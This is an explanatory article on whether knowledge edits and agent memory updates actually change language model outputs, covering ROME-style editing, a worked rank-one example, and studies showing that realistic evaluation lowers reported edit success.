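# Whether memory updates and knowledge edits actually change language model behaviour, and how to test it

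## What gets updated, and how an update can fail to reach the output

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a text. It learns facts during training, and those facts stay fixed once training stops. Someone has to supply any later change, such as a new head of government or delivery address. Developers can train the model further, overwrite a single fact in its parameters, or keep notes outside the model and add them to its input when a question arrives. An *update* is any such deliberate change to what a model stores. A *knowledge edit* is an update that targets the parameters and should replace one answer with another. For example, before an edit a model might complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with the old answer, "Seattle". After the edit, it should give the new answer, "Paris".

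Every update changes something engineers can measure, such as some of the model's weights or the rows in a database. The people who rely on the system want the model to answer and act differently wherever the updated fact matters, but a measurable change does not guarantee this. Even when an answer does change, the system may still contain the old information.

### Where a language model holds information

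The most permanent place to make an update is the *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. *Activations* are the temporary numbers that the model computes while it processes a text. For each token, the model passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, usually called an MLP, which transforms each token's state separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state, so it is a running sum of contributions from all the layers so far. The model computes its next-token prediction from the final sum.

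The *context* is the text given to the model, including instructions, the conversation and any pasted documents. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) likens it to human working memory, which also has limited capacity. The last place is an *external store*, such as a set of files, a database or a searchable index of past conversations. Nothing in the store affects an answer until software copies it into the context. Agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions over many steps, depend heavily on such stores, and "agent memory" usually means an external store together with the rules for writing and reading it. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include memory held in weights and in internal states.

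### How each place is updated

Adding text to the context changes it for as long as the text stays there. Activations vanish after use, so researchers alter them mainly for experiments. Lasting updates change the weights or the memory store.

*Fine-tuning* is further training on new examples. It adjusts the weights slightly to reduce a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired text. Because the same weights serve many purposes, fine-tuning on new material can damage old abilities. The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes old material into the new. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) distinguishes experience replay, which keeps a portion of the old training data, from generative replay, which uses a model to produce substitutes for it. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) explains that replay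 helps because it makes the weights converge to a point that still fits the old facts.

Knowledge editing tries to avoid broad retraining. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) write its general objective as a weighted sum of two penalties, one for failing to give the new answer on the edited prompts and one for changing the model's answers to other prompts. Some editing methods use constrained fine-tuning, some train a second network to predict the weight change, and others calculate the change directly.

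Writing to an agent's memory can be as simple as saving the raw conversation. Many systems instead have a model extract facts or write a summary, then compare each new fact with similar ones already in the store and decide whether to add it, use it to replace an entry, or leave the store unchanged. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this decision can go wrong: a small model, Qwen-3 0.6B, overwrites a fact about a user's car with an unrelated preference for hiking, and the error goes unnoticed until somebody asks about the car.

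### From writing to output

An update changes what a model does only if five conditions hold. The information must be stored, it must be available when it is needed, and the computation that produces the answer must read it. It must then outweigh whatever favours a different answer, and the model must express it in its output.

An agent can appear to work correctly even when an error occurred as its memory was written. In a test from *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers removed a figure from an agent's memory, leaving a record that warehouse positioning cut lead time "by a significant amount". The agent gave exactly that answer. When asked to reflect, the model found no error because the answer matched the record. Only a separate check for the missing quantity traced the error to the writing step.

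Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, measured how much accuracy is lost at each step. They built 48 artificial histories with random codes as answers, so that no model could know the answers from training. They then gave the model first the correct item from the store and then the original event, and measured how far accuracy recovered each time. Where a model had compressed the history into notes, 80% of the shortfall came from writing the notes. Where the store held the original text in searchable chunks, 81% came from retrieval. Both models in the study were small (7 and 8 billion parameters), and a model that writes better notes might well lose less.

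Whether a stored value is available also depends on how a request calls for it. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, compared direct questions about a stored value with tasks that need the value but don't ask for it, such as drafting an email to "my gym". Accuracy was lower on the tasks, partly because an indirect request makes a poor search query, and most of the failed replies still looked like finished work. Edits to a model's weights have a similar problem. An edit that changes how the model completes "The Space Needle is" may not change its answer to a question that names the city and asks for its landmark.

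A model can still answer wrongly after a relevant memory has been retrieved. In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about long conversations under nine combinations of writing and retrieval methods. Depending on the combination, the model got 11–46% of all questions wrong when the context lacked sufficient information, and a further 4–8% wrong when the context contained at least one relevant memory. The first range combines retrieval failures with cases where the store never held enough detail.

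To separate errors in writing, retrieval and use of evidence, Zhu and colleagues run the agent normally, then with perfect retrieval from its own store, then with the original evidence provided. Suppose accuracy were 50%, 65% and 90% in those runs. Retrieval would account for 15 points of error, writing for 25, and the model's use of good evidence for the remaining 10. They treat these figures as a guide to which stage needs repair, not as an exact causal breakdown.

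A model can read a correction in its context, and be influenced by it, but still give the memorised answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that several separate mechanisms add up to produce a recalled fact, each insufficient alone. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads (components of the model's attention layers) that consistently push towards the memorised answer and others that push towards the answer in the context. A model can also fail to express what it knows. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which internal measurements show perfect knowledge of an answer that the model is very unlikely to generate even once in repeated sampling.

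### A locate-then-edit change, worked through

The competition between contributions is easiest to see in ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), an editing method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Methods of this family first locate a place in the network that seems responsible for a fact and then rewrite weights there. However, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) later found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the located site does not predict where editing works.

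ROME treats one weight matrix W, in the MLP of a middle layer, as a lookup table. The input to the matrix at the last token of the subject's name serves as a key, and the output is a value that carries properties of the subject. The method has three steps:

1. Find the key k\* for the subject, by averaging the matrix's input over texts that end in the subject's name after various short random openings.
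2. Find the wanted value v\*. A search looks for the output vector that makes the whole model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "[subject] is a".
3. Change W so that k\* yields v\*, while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarises which keys commonly occur in ordinary text, and is used to reduce the change's effect on them. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row.

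A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The subject's key is (1, 0) and the wanted value is (0, 1). The formula gives the change [[−1, 0], [1, 0]], written row by row. Its size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is √2, or about 1.41. The edited matrix is [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended.

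Now let the first coordinate of the final sum be the score of the old answer and the second the score of the new one, with the higher score winning. The result depends on what the other layers add:

| Situation | Edited layer | Other layers | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | old |
| After the edit | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | new |
| After the edit, weak competition | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | new |
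| After the edit, strong competition | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | old |

The edited layer is the same in the last three rows, and the stored pair is perfect in each. In the last row, the edit cuts the old answer's lead from 3 to 1, but the output does not change.

The edit also changes the layer's output for keys it was not meant to affect. For a related subject with the key (0.8, 0.6), the original layer returned (0.8, 0.6), which favours the old answer. The edited layer returns (0, 1.4), so this subject's answer flips as well. Requiring the layer to leave (0.8, 0.6) unchanged prevents this, but the change to the weights then has to be [[−1, 4/3], [1, −4/3]]. This change is larger, with a size of about 2.36, but does less collateral damage.

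Real ROME has some protection against strong competition, because the search for v\* runs the whole model and can find a larger value, say (0, 3), which outweighs (2, 0). But the search covers only a limited set of prompts, and different wording can change what the other layers add. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. After they edited a model to name a new US president, putting the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the edited prompt brought back the old answer. They traced such reversals partly to attention heads in later layers, which carry the old answer to the position where the model makes its prediction. With AlphaEdit, a later relative of ROME, the edited prompts succeeded 100% of the time on Llama-3 8B, but adding a Wikipedia summary of the old answer brought that answer back in about 73% of cases.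 Xie and colleagues selected their test items for this vulnerability, so the 73% does not estimate how often ordinary edits fail.

### Stored but unused, hidden but not erased

In the last row of the table, the new information is *stored but unused*. The update is detectable in the model or its memory, but outputs that should depend on it do not change. The row with weak competition shows the opposite failure, in which the old answer is *hidden but not erased*. The output has changed, but the other layers still contribute 0.5 to the old answer, and anything that weakens the edited layer's contribution will bring that answer back.

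Models can also fail to recall facts they learned in ordinary training. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which ran in the reverse direction. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Some of this gap arises because a fact needed four correct answers to count as known but only one to count as encoded. The stricter test does not explain the whole gap, because letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, with no change to the weights.

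The evidence that edited models retain hidden knowledge comes from undoing edits. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied edits made with ROME and with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts at once. They trained a single mask, a fixed pattern of weights to set to zero, and tested it on edits not used in its training. Zeroing between 4.5% and 15.3% of an edited layer's weights made the models prefer the old answer again in 68–82% of these cases. Because the same mask was used for all the facts, it could not have supplied the individual answers, so they must have survived elsewhere in the model. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, recovered the unedited model's top answer for about 80% of held-out edited facts without changing the weights, by adding a learned prefix before the question.

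Different failures matter to different people. A company that has corrected a price cares whether the model uses the new price, while someone who wants private data removed cares whether the model still contains it.

### The standard edit scores

Researchers usually judge a knowledge edit by three scores. *Efficacy*, also called reliability, is success on the edited prompt. *Generalisation* is success on paraphrases of that prompt. *Locality*, also called specificity, is the absence of change on prompts the edit should not affect. All three are necessary. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on single facts, efficacy was 100% and generalisation 97%. But on nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects, the model assigned a higher probability to the edit's new answer than to the true one.

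The names of the metrics vary less than the calculations behind them. On CounterFact, a set of 21,919 deliberately false facts, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Hase and colleagues compute the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) requires the new answer to be the model's top choice. If an edit raises the new answer's probability from 1% to 5%, while the old answer is at 4% and a third word is at 30%, it scores 1 by the first rule, 0.04 by the second, and 0 by the third.

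Locality scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Meng and colleagues found that testing randomly chosen facts reveals little damage, because an edit mostly affects similar subjects, so they test subjects for which the old answer is still true. Locality can also trade off against other scores. *ALOE* (2026), which scores by exact match, reports that after a long series of edits to Qwen3-8B, ROME kept its accuracy on rephrased prompts only with locality at or below 0.20. Good published scores may not carry over to practical use either. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Yang and colleagues showed in 2025 that success can fall when the edited model is asked natural questions and writes its answers freely.

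### Four measurements that do not stand in for one another

Weight distance measures how far the weights moved, but not in which direction. In the two-dimensional example, the larger change (2.36) left the neighbouring subject unchanged, but the smaller one (1.41) did not.

Training loss measures how well a model predicts its training text. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves that a simplified model can store facts and reach nearly the lowest possible loss in training. It also proves that those facts may remain inaccessible if later fine-tuning covers too few of the forms in which they were stored. Because the model has only one layer, the proof shows that a gap between storing and accessing facts can exist but does not estimate its size in practice.

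Answer probability is a closer measure of behaviour, but an edit may raise it and still leave it too low to affect the output. Holmov and colleagues report that ROME raised the new answer to an average probability of 0.87 in GPT-2 XL but only about 0.0002 in Llama 3.2. In both edited models, the old answer was almost never more probable than the new one, so a score based on that comparison would rate the edits as equally successful. The Llama figures look too low to be reliable, since the unedited model gave the true answers an average probability of 0.00002. This is also a reason not to rely only on comparing two answers.

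A log of memory writes shows only that text was stored. One agent tested by Zhu and colleagues kept every round of its conversations, so it lost nothing from storage over 50 sessions. With GPT-4o mini as the model, its accuracy on facts that had never changed still fell by 37 percentage points between the eighth session and the last, as similar entries accumulated and crowded out the right ones. When a fact had changed, the agent gave an outdated value 57% of the time.

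## Re-scoring knowledge edits with ordinary question answering

The simplest way to test a knowledge edit is to ask the model the question and mark its answer, but most editing research uses a test that is easier to pass. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct wrong answers from Llama-2-7b-chat, then marked the edited models as an ordinary question-answering benchmark would. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% under the scoring that editing papers normally use.

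### The questions and the methods

Yang and colleagues built a dataset, QAEdit, from 19,249 questions in three existing benchmarks: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The answers in QAEdit are true, unlike the false ones in CounterFact, so a successful edit corrects a real error. They paired each question with a paraphrase written by GPT-4, to test generalisation, and with an unrelated question from ZsRE, an older dataset common in editing research, to test locality. QAEdit has no questions that test the edited fact through negation, multiple choice or multi-step reasoning.

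The researchers edited each of three models only on the questions it had answered incorrectly (10,213 to 12,715 per model), starting every edit from a fresh copy. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they tested FT-M, which fine-tunes the model on the new answer, and MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight change. The other two methods, GRACE and WISE, leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a lookup table of replacement activations, which it uses when an input closely resembles an edited one. WISE stores edits in a side memory and sends each query either to that memory or to the original weights.

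On Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M corrected 61.1% of the errors, ROME 58.5%, MEMIT 55.2%, MEND 33.3%, WISE 21.6% and GRACE 1.2%. When Yang and colleagues scored the older datasets the same way, average efficacy across the three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, so the new questions do not explain the low scores.

### Four scoring choices

The usual scoring differs from ordinary question answering in four ways, which Yang and colleagues varied separately on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama-3-8b.

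The first difference is the prompt. Editing papers generally test with the exact text used for the edit. The realistic version puts "Please answer the question:" in front and labels the question and answer.

The second is *teacher forcing*, which means scoring a model while feeding it the correct earlier words of the answer. Suppose the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" but the edited model would begin with "Juan". Under teacher forcing, the model still receives "Horacio" before it predicts the second word, and may then get "Coppola" right. In ordinary use, it would have to continue from "Juan".

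The third is the metric, which is usually the share of the answer's tokens that match. The model in this example could therefore score 50% for an answer it would never give. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o-mini judge each whole answer right or wrong.

The last difference is where the output ends. The usual scoring cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which nobody knows in advance when the model is in use. The realistic version lets the model write until it produces a stop signal.

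Four of their comparisons fit together into a sequence, in which each row of the table keeps the changes above it (efficacy, %):

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added to the prompt | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge replaces token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
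| Output runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The size of each effect depends on the other choices. Removing teacher forcing lowers the average score across the five methods by 19 points when the prompt contains the instruction, but by only 4 when the prompt is only the edited question. In the second case, most edited models begin the answer correctly, so there are few early mistakes for teacher forcing to correct.

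### Failing to stop and failing to store

A low score under realistic conditions might mean that the edit never took hold. It might also mean that the model gives the right answer and then keeps writing. Comparing output cut at the correct length with output left to run separates these cases, because the cut version shows whether the right answer came first. With the bare question, no teacher forcing and the judge as marker, efficacy (%) was:

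| Output | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at the correct length | 100.0 | 95.4 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 70.0 |
| Runs to its natural end | 20.2 | 47.8 | 46.1 | 30.1 | 4.6 |

FT-M always produced the right answer first, but it failed four times out of five when it could continue, because it did not stop after the answer. Some of the continuations are harmless. For example, one model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times. Under the judge's instructions, a repeated answer is wrong, although an application that kept only the first few words would have shown the user a correct reply. Other continuations make the answer wrong, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" where the right answer was April 1st.

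The exact stop rule may also affect scores. ROME scored 69.1% on Llama-3-8b in the main experiment but 55.6% in the controlled one, a difference too large for the sampling of 3,000 questions to explain. Yang and colleagues list full stops and line breaks among the stop signals for the main experiment, but mention only an end-of-text marker for the controlled one. They also do not report how often the unedited model keeps generating text after a correct answer, so it is unclear how much of the problem editing caused.

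Extra text generated after the answer does not explain every failure. With the instruction in the prompt and the output cut at the correct length, ROME still missed 22% of the answers, WISE 52% and GRACE nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues attribute the low scores of GRACE and WISE under realistic evaluation mainly to errors after a correct answer. For GRACE on Llama-3-8b, that explanation holds only when the question is asked without an instruction. When an instruction precedes the question, the right answer doesn't appear at all, presumably because the input no longer resembles the stored one closely enough. The edit is still in the lookup table, but the model doesn't use it.

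A correct first answer also doesn't prove that the model has learned a fact it can use elsewhere. On paraphrased QAEdit questions, the average score across models and methods was 77.9% under the usual scoring and 35.1% under realistic scoring.

### Rankings that depend on the metric

If every method lost the same amount under stricter scoring, the usual scores would at least put them in the right order. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that they sometimes do not. They made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and scored the results in three ways: the share of the answer's tokens that the model ranked first, whether it found the new answer more probable than the old one, and whether 20 tokens of generated text contained the expected answer. Besides MEMIT and LoRA, which fine-tunes small added matrices, they tested two methods that leave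 the weights alone and put new facts in the prompt. One supplies every fact in the batch and the other only the four that best match the question. The CounterFact results (%) were:

| Method | Tokens matched | New answer more probable | Answer in generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts in the prompt | 39.1 | 79.4 | 51.1 |
| Retrieved facts in the prompt | 36.5 | 80.0 | 50.5 |
| MEMIT | 31.2 | 86.6 | 46.2 |
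| LoRA | 35.6 | 68.8 | 44.2 |
| No edit | 9.5 | 61.4 | 20.0 |

MEMIT is the best editor on the standard CounterFact test, which compares two probabilities, and the worst when scored by token matching. Both prompt-based methods beat it on generated text.

The unedited model scores as high as 61.4% because these figures pool questions whose answers should change with questions whose answers should not. Pooling can make leaving the model unedited look like the best option. RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits, deliberately includes questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, and the unedited GPT-J had the highest score on it for generated text, at 54.3%.

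Searching generated text for the expected string can pass a wrong answer if the string appears later in the reply. GPT-J continued a prompt about where Alcide De Gasperi worked with "the Italian Parliament", then added that he was born in Rome. The expected answer was Rome, so the reply passed. With Yang and colleagues' judge, extra text more often turns a right answer into a failure. On 200 replies that people had also marked, string matching agreed with them 88–92% of the time, depending on the dataset, and a 32-billion-parameter judge model agreed 90–96% of the time.

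### A thousand edits in sequence

A model in service needs many corrections over time, so Yang and colleagues also applied 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to the same model. Under realistic scoring, FT-M kept an average efficacy of 40.5% across the three models, but at great cost to everything else: its locality was 7.2% on Llama-2, 20.4% on Mistral and 0.4% on Llama-3. The other five methods averaged about 2.8% efficacy. (The paper gives 9.3% for them, but that figure includes FT-M.)

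GRACE had perfect locality on all three models and an efficacy of about 2%. WISE behaved similarly on ZsRE, with locality of at least 97% and efficacy between 1.7% and 21.5%. A procedure that changed nothing would also have perfect locality, so a high locality score means little unless the edits also work.

When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply five batches of 20 edits, the later batches sharply reduced success on the first and were less successful even when first applied. Larger batches helped MEMIT, which did best with all its edits in a single batch, but hurt FT-M. After 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, neither method reached a 30% success rate at any batch size.

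Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found similar results using free generation and a different judge. ROME and MEND collapsed as edits accumulated. AlphaEdit kept 69.5% efficacy on ZsRE with Llama-3.1-8B, but its locality was only 8.4%. That figure is less bad than it sounds, because the locality measure must count correct answers rather than unchanged ones. Even before editing, another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, scored only 15.5%, which AlphaEdit reduced to 8.0%.

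The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as most leading models now do. AlphaEdit's efficacy on it was 46% after sequential editing, while a method that retrieves the new fact and puts it in the context reached 90%. Sometimes the edited model could produce the new answer as its next word, but its reasoning then returned to the outdated fact.

### Methods built for long sequences

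Several newer editors have far better reported results after thousands or even millions of edits. They largely prevent the collapse that the usual scoring detects, but only part of the evidence comes from ordinary question answering.

MEMOIR (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds an extra weight matrix and writes each edit to a limited subset of its columns. It uses the matrix only when a prompt's activation pattern resembles that of an edited prompt. On ZsRE with Llama-3 8B, its efficacy was 95% after 1,000 edits and 90% after 7,000, with locality of at least 99%. These tests follow the protocol of the original WISE paper, which Yang and colleagues cite as an example of the usual scoring.

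Papers differ in more than their scoring. Wang and colleagues report 100% efficacy for GRACE after 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3, while Yang and colleagues report 26.4% under the usual scoring and 3.3% under realistic scoring. Differences in settings or implementation must explain much of the gap between 100% and 26.4%.

*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rescales the model's activations and gradients using running averages over all the edits so far, then calculates each weight change from them in one step. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this rescaling keeps updates small, stops them interfering with one another, and improves as edits accumulate. Their own method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up period and a fuller form of rescaling. After 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3 8B, UltraEdit scored 90.1% and StableEdit 90.6%. UltraEdit still scored 83.5%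 after two million edits from its own benchmark.

Gu and colleagues call their main metric "Exact Match", but the scores of unedited models suggest that it gives partial credit for matching tokens. Ma and colleagues report the same UltraEdit results on ZsRE as Gu and colleagues, and give the unedited GPT-J an efficacy of 27.2%. Pohl and colleagues measured 27.8% for the same model by token matching and 6.6% from generated text. If the metric matches tokens, a score of 90% is weaker evidence of what the model would write unaided than it appears. Gu and colleagues also ran an LLM judge modelled on the one in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, and report that UltraEdit still led. Cost limited that check to ZsRE, so it does not cover the result after two million edits.

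The unedited models' scores also change how to interpret an experiment in which Gu and colleagues removed the rescaling. Average efficacy over three models fell from 84.47% to 36.15%, which they describe as a drastic drop. Ma and colleagues' figures give the same average, 36.15%, for these three models before any editing. Without rescaling, the procedure apparently had almost no effect, but a reader who assumed a 0% baseline would think that about a third of the edits had worked.

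Locality scores also need careful interpretation. After StableEdit made 20,000 edits based on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3's score on supposedly unrelated questions rose from 0.3% to 69.2%, so many of its answers must have changed. The edits may have raised the score by teaching the model the dataset's answer format.

Even the number of edits isn't directly comparable across papers. UltraEdit and StableEdit process edits in batches of 100, so 20,000 edits mean 200 changes to the weights, whereas MEMOIR makes a separate change for each edit. AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama-3 was 2% after 5,000 edits made one at a time in Wang and colleagues' tests, but 74% after 20,000 edits in batches of 100 in Gu and colleagues' tests.

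### Edits preceded by distracting context

Xie and colleagues used added context to bring back old answers, but they tested only items selected for their vulnerability. Park, Choi and colleagues built a broader test, CHED, from 21,782 CounterFact facts in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025). Before the edited prompt, CHED adds a short sentence containing the subject, the old answer, the new answer or a word related to one of them. For example, if an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention FIBA, basketball's governing body. An edit succeeds only if the model's next 50 tokens include the new answer and not the old one.

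Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each method. CoRE is their own variant of MEMIT. It prepares each edit using several different contexts and penalises differences between the internal states they produce. Success rates (%) were:

| Text before the prompt | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Contains a word related to the old answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
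| Names the old answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Names the new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

When the context names the new answer, the test counts the unedited model as successful 40% of the time, so such a test needs an unedited model for comparison. MEMIT scores 90.9% without context, but it scores zero in *The Mirage of Model Editing* after 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8b. Differences in method may explain the gap. Yang and colleagues made their edits one at a time, which MEMIT handles poorly, and their judge can fail an answer for trailing text that Park and colleagues' rule would ignore.

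The CHED figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary conversation. Park and colleagues chose words related to the old answer partly because they disrupted edits most, and their rule counts a reply as a failure even if it mentions the old answer only as something that used to be true. They did check whether any added text would have the same effect, by replacing the related word with a random one. With output limited to 10 tokens, MEMIT succeeded 86.5% of the time after a sentence with the related word and 88.2% after one with the random word. The difference was much larger when the sentence came from the user in a chat format, with success rates of 73.9% and 85.2%.

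An edit can also survive a distracting context because the editing has damaged the model. With EMMET, another relative of MEMIT, 78.0% of edits survived a context that named the old answer, compared with 55.4% for CoRE. But EMMET had cut the model's average score on five general tests, including commonsense reasoning and coding, from 49.9% to 7.4%.

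## Asking about the edited fact in other forms: negation, true or false, multiple choice

Most of the tests so far check whether the model gives the new answer, in the edited wording or another. An edit that only made the model produce one word after one name could pass many of them. A *contrast question* is about the same fact but has a different right answer. Suppose an edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. If the model now treats this as true, it should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but name some other language if the prompt ends in "is not". It should also call the statement about English true and the one about French false, and choose English when offered both.

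If the edit has only linked the subject's name to the word "English", the model will also produce "English" after "is not". But unedited models often ignore "not" too, so a wrong answer to a negated prompt does not by itself show that the edit is faulty.

### Negated edits and negated questions

Liu and colleagues tested nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits from each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They edited each fact in its plain form ("is English") or its negated form ("is not English"), then asked either the plain or the negated question. For each of the four combinations, they counted how often the output exactly matched the edit's target, "English". Matches should be common when the edit and the question have the same form, and rare when they differ.

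The results for MEMIT on Llama-3 (% of outputs that match the target) were:

| Dataset | Plain edit, plain question | Plain edit, negated question | Negated edit, negated question | Negated edit, plain question | Rectified efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 | 22.6 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 9.9 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 26.7 |
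| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 | 50.7 |

*Rectified efficacy*, the summary score in the last column, is the average of the two results that should be high minus the average of the two that should be low. For Multi-CounterFact, the first average is 98.0 and the second 75.45, a difference of 22.55. A perfect editor would score 100. A model would score 0 if it always gave the target or never gave it, so rectified efficacy has to be read alongside ordinary efficacy. For example, EMMET's 7.0 on Wiki-CounterFact with Qwen mostly reflects failed edits, because its efficacy was only 10.8%.

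Across all methods and datasets, rectified efficacy ranged from 6.2 to 51.2 on Llama-3 and from 0.7 to 27.5 on Qwen. These ranges use recalculated values because a few of the published averages do not match the figures they summarise. Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses entirely on every dataset. They compare edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. In their view, an edit likewise produces the desired word through a shortcut, without changing what the model understands.

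The Wiki-CounterFact results do not fit that description, because on Llama-3 the nine methods produced the target for 65–78% of plain questions but only 4–8% of negated ones. This does not prove that the models understood "not", since an exact-match score shows only that they wrote something other than the target. How often the same edited model appears to ignore "not" depends on the score. After MEMIT edits, it produced the target for 6% of the negated questions, but Liu and colleagues found that it still gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 80.3% of them.

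In a sentence like the one about Darrieux, "not" comes after her name. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal state at the name is the same with or without "not". MEMIT and its relatives act at that position, so the edited layers push towards "English" equally in both sentences. Any difference in the output has to come from later processing of the word "not". A negated question therefore tests the edit and the model's general handling of negation together.

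### How often unedited models ignore "not"

Liu and colleagues don't report negated-question scores for the unedited models or for models given the new fact in their prompt. Their appendix adds the probability-based scores but not these comparisons. Later work on negation partly fills this gap.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight unedited models plain questions and their negated versions. Where a model had answered the plain question correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer again, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?" The average rate ranged from 37% to 71%, depending on the model. Four of the models repeated their answers at these rates (%):

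| Model | Known facts, as questions | Known facts, as unfinished sentences | Invented people, facts in the prompt | Invented world, facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.7 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.6 | 47.5 | 36.7 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 65.1 |

The second column is the closest match to the editing experiment, because its prompts have the same form as the Darrieux sentence and Llama 3.1 is a close relative of Llama-3. Without any edit, Llama 3.1 repeated its answer 86.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact. The facts and the scoring differ, so the gap between the two numbers does not measure the effect of editing, but they give no reason to think that editing made negation harder for the model. The last two columns show that supplying the fact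 as text does not solve the problem either, even for recent commercial models.

A model might fail negated questions about edited facts unusually often simply because it is confident in the new answers. Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it, and a successful edit can make the new answer very probable. A fair baseline would therefore use unedited facts that the model answers with similar confidence.

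Yoon and colleagues also trained Gemma 3-12B to handle negation better. On negated questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, the share of correct answers that changed rose from 58% to 97%, while accuracy on the plain questions stayed at about 22%. A low score on negated questions can therefore reflect poor handling of "not" rather than a missing fact.

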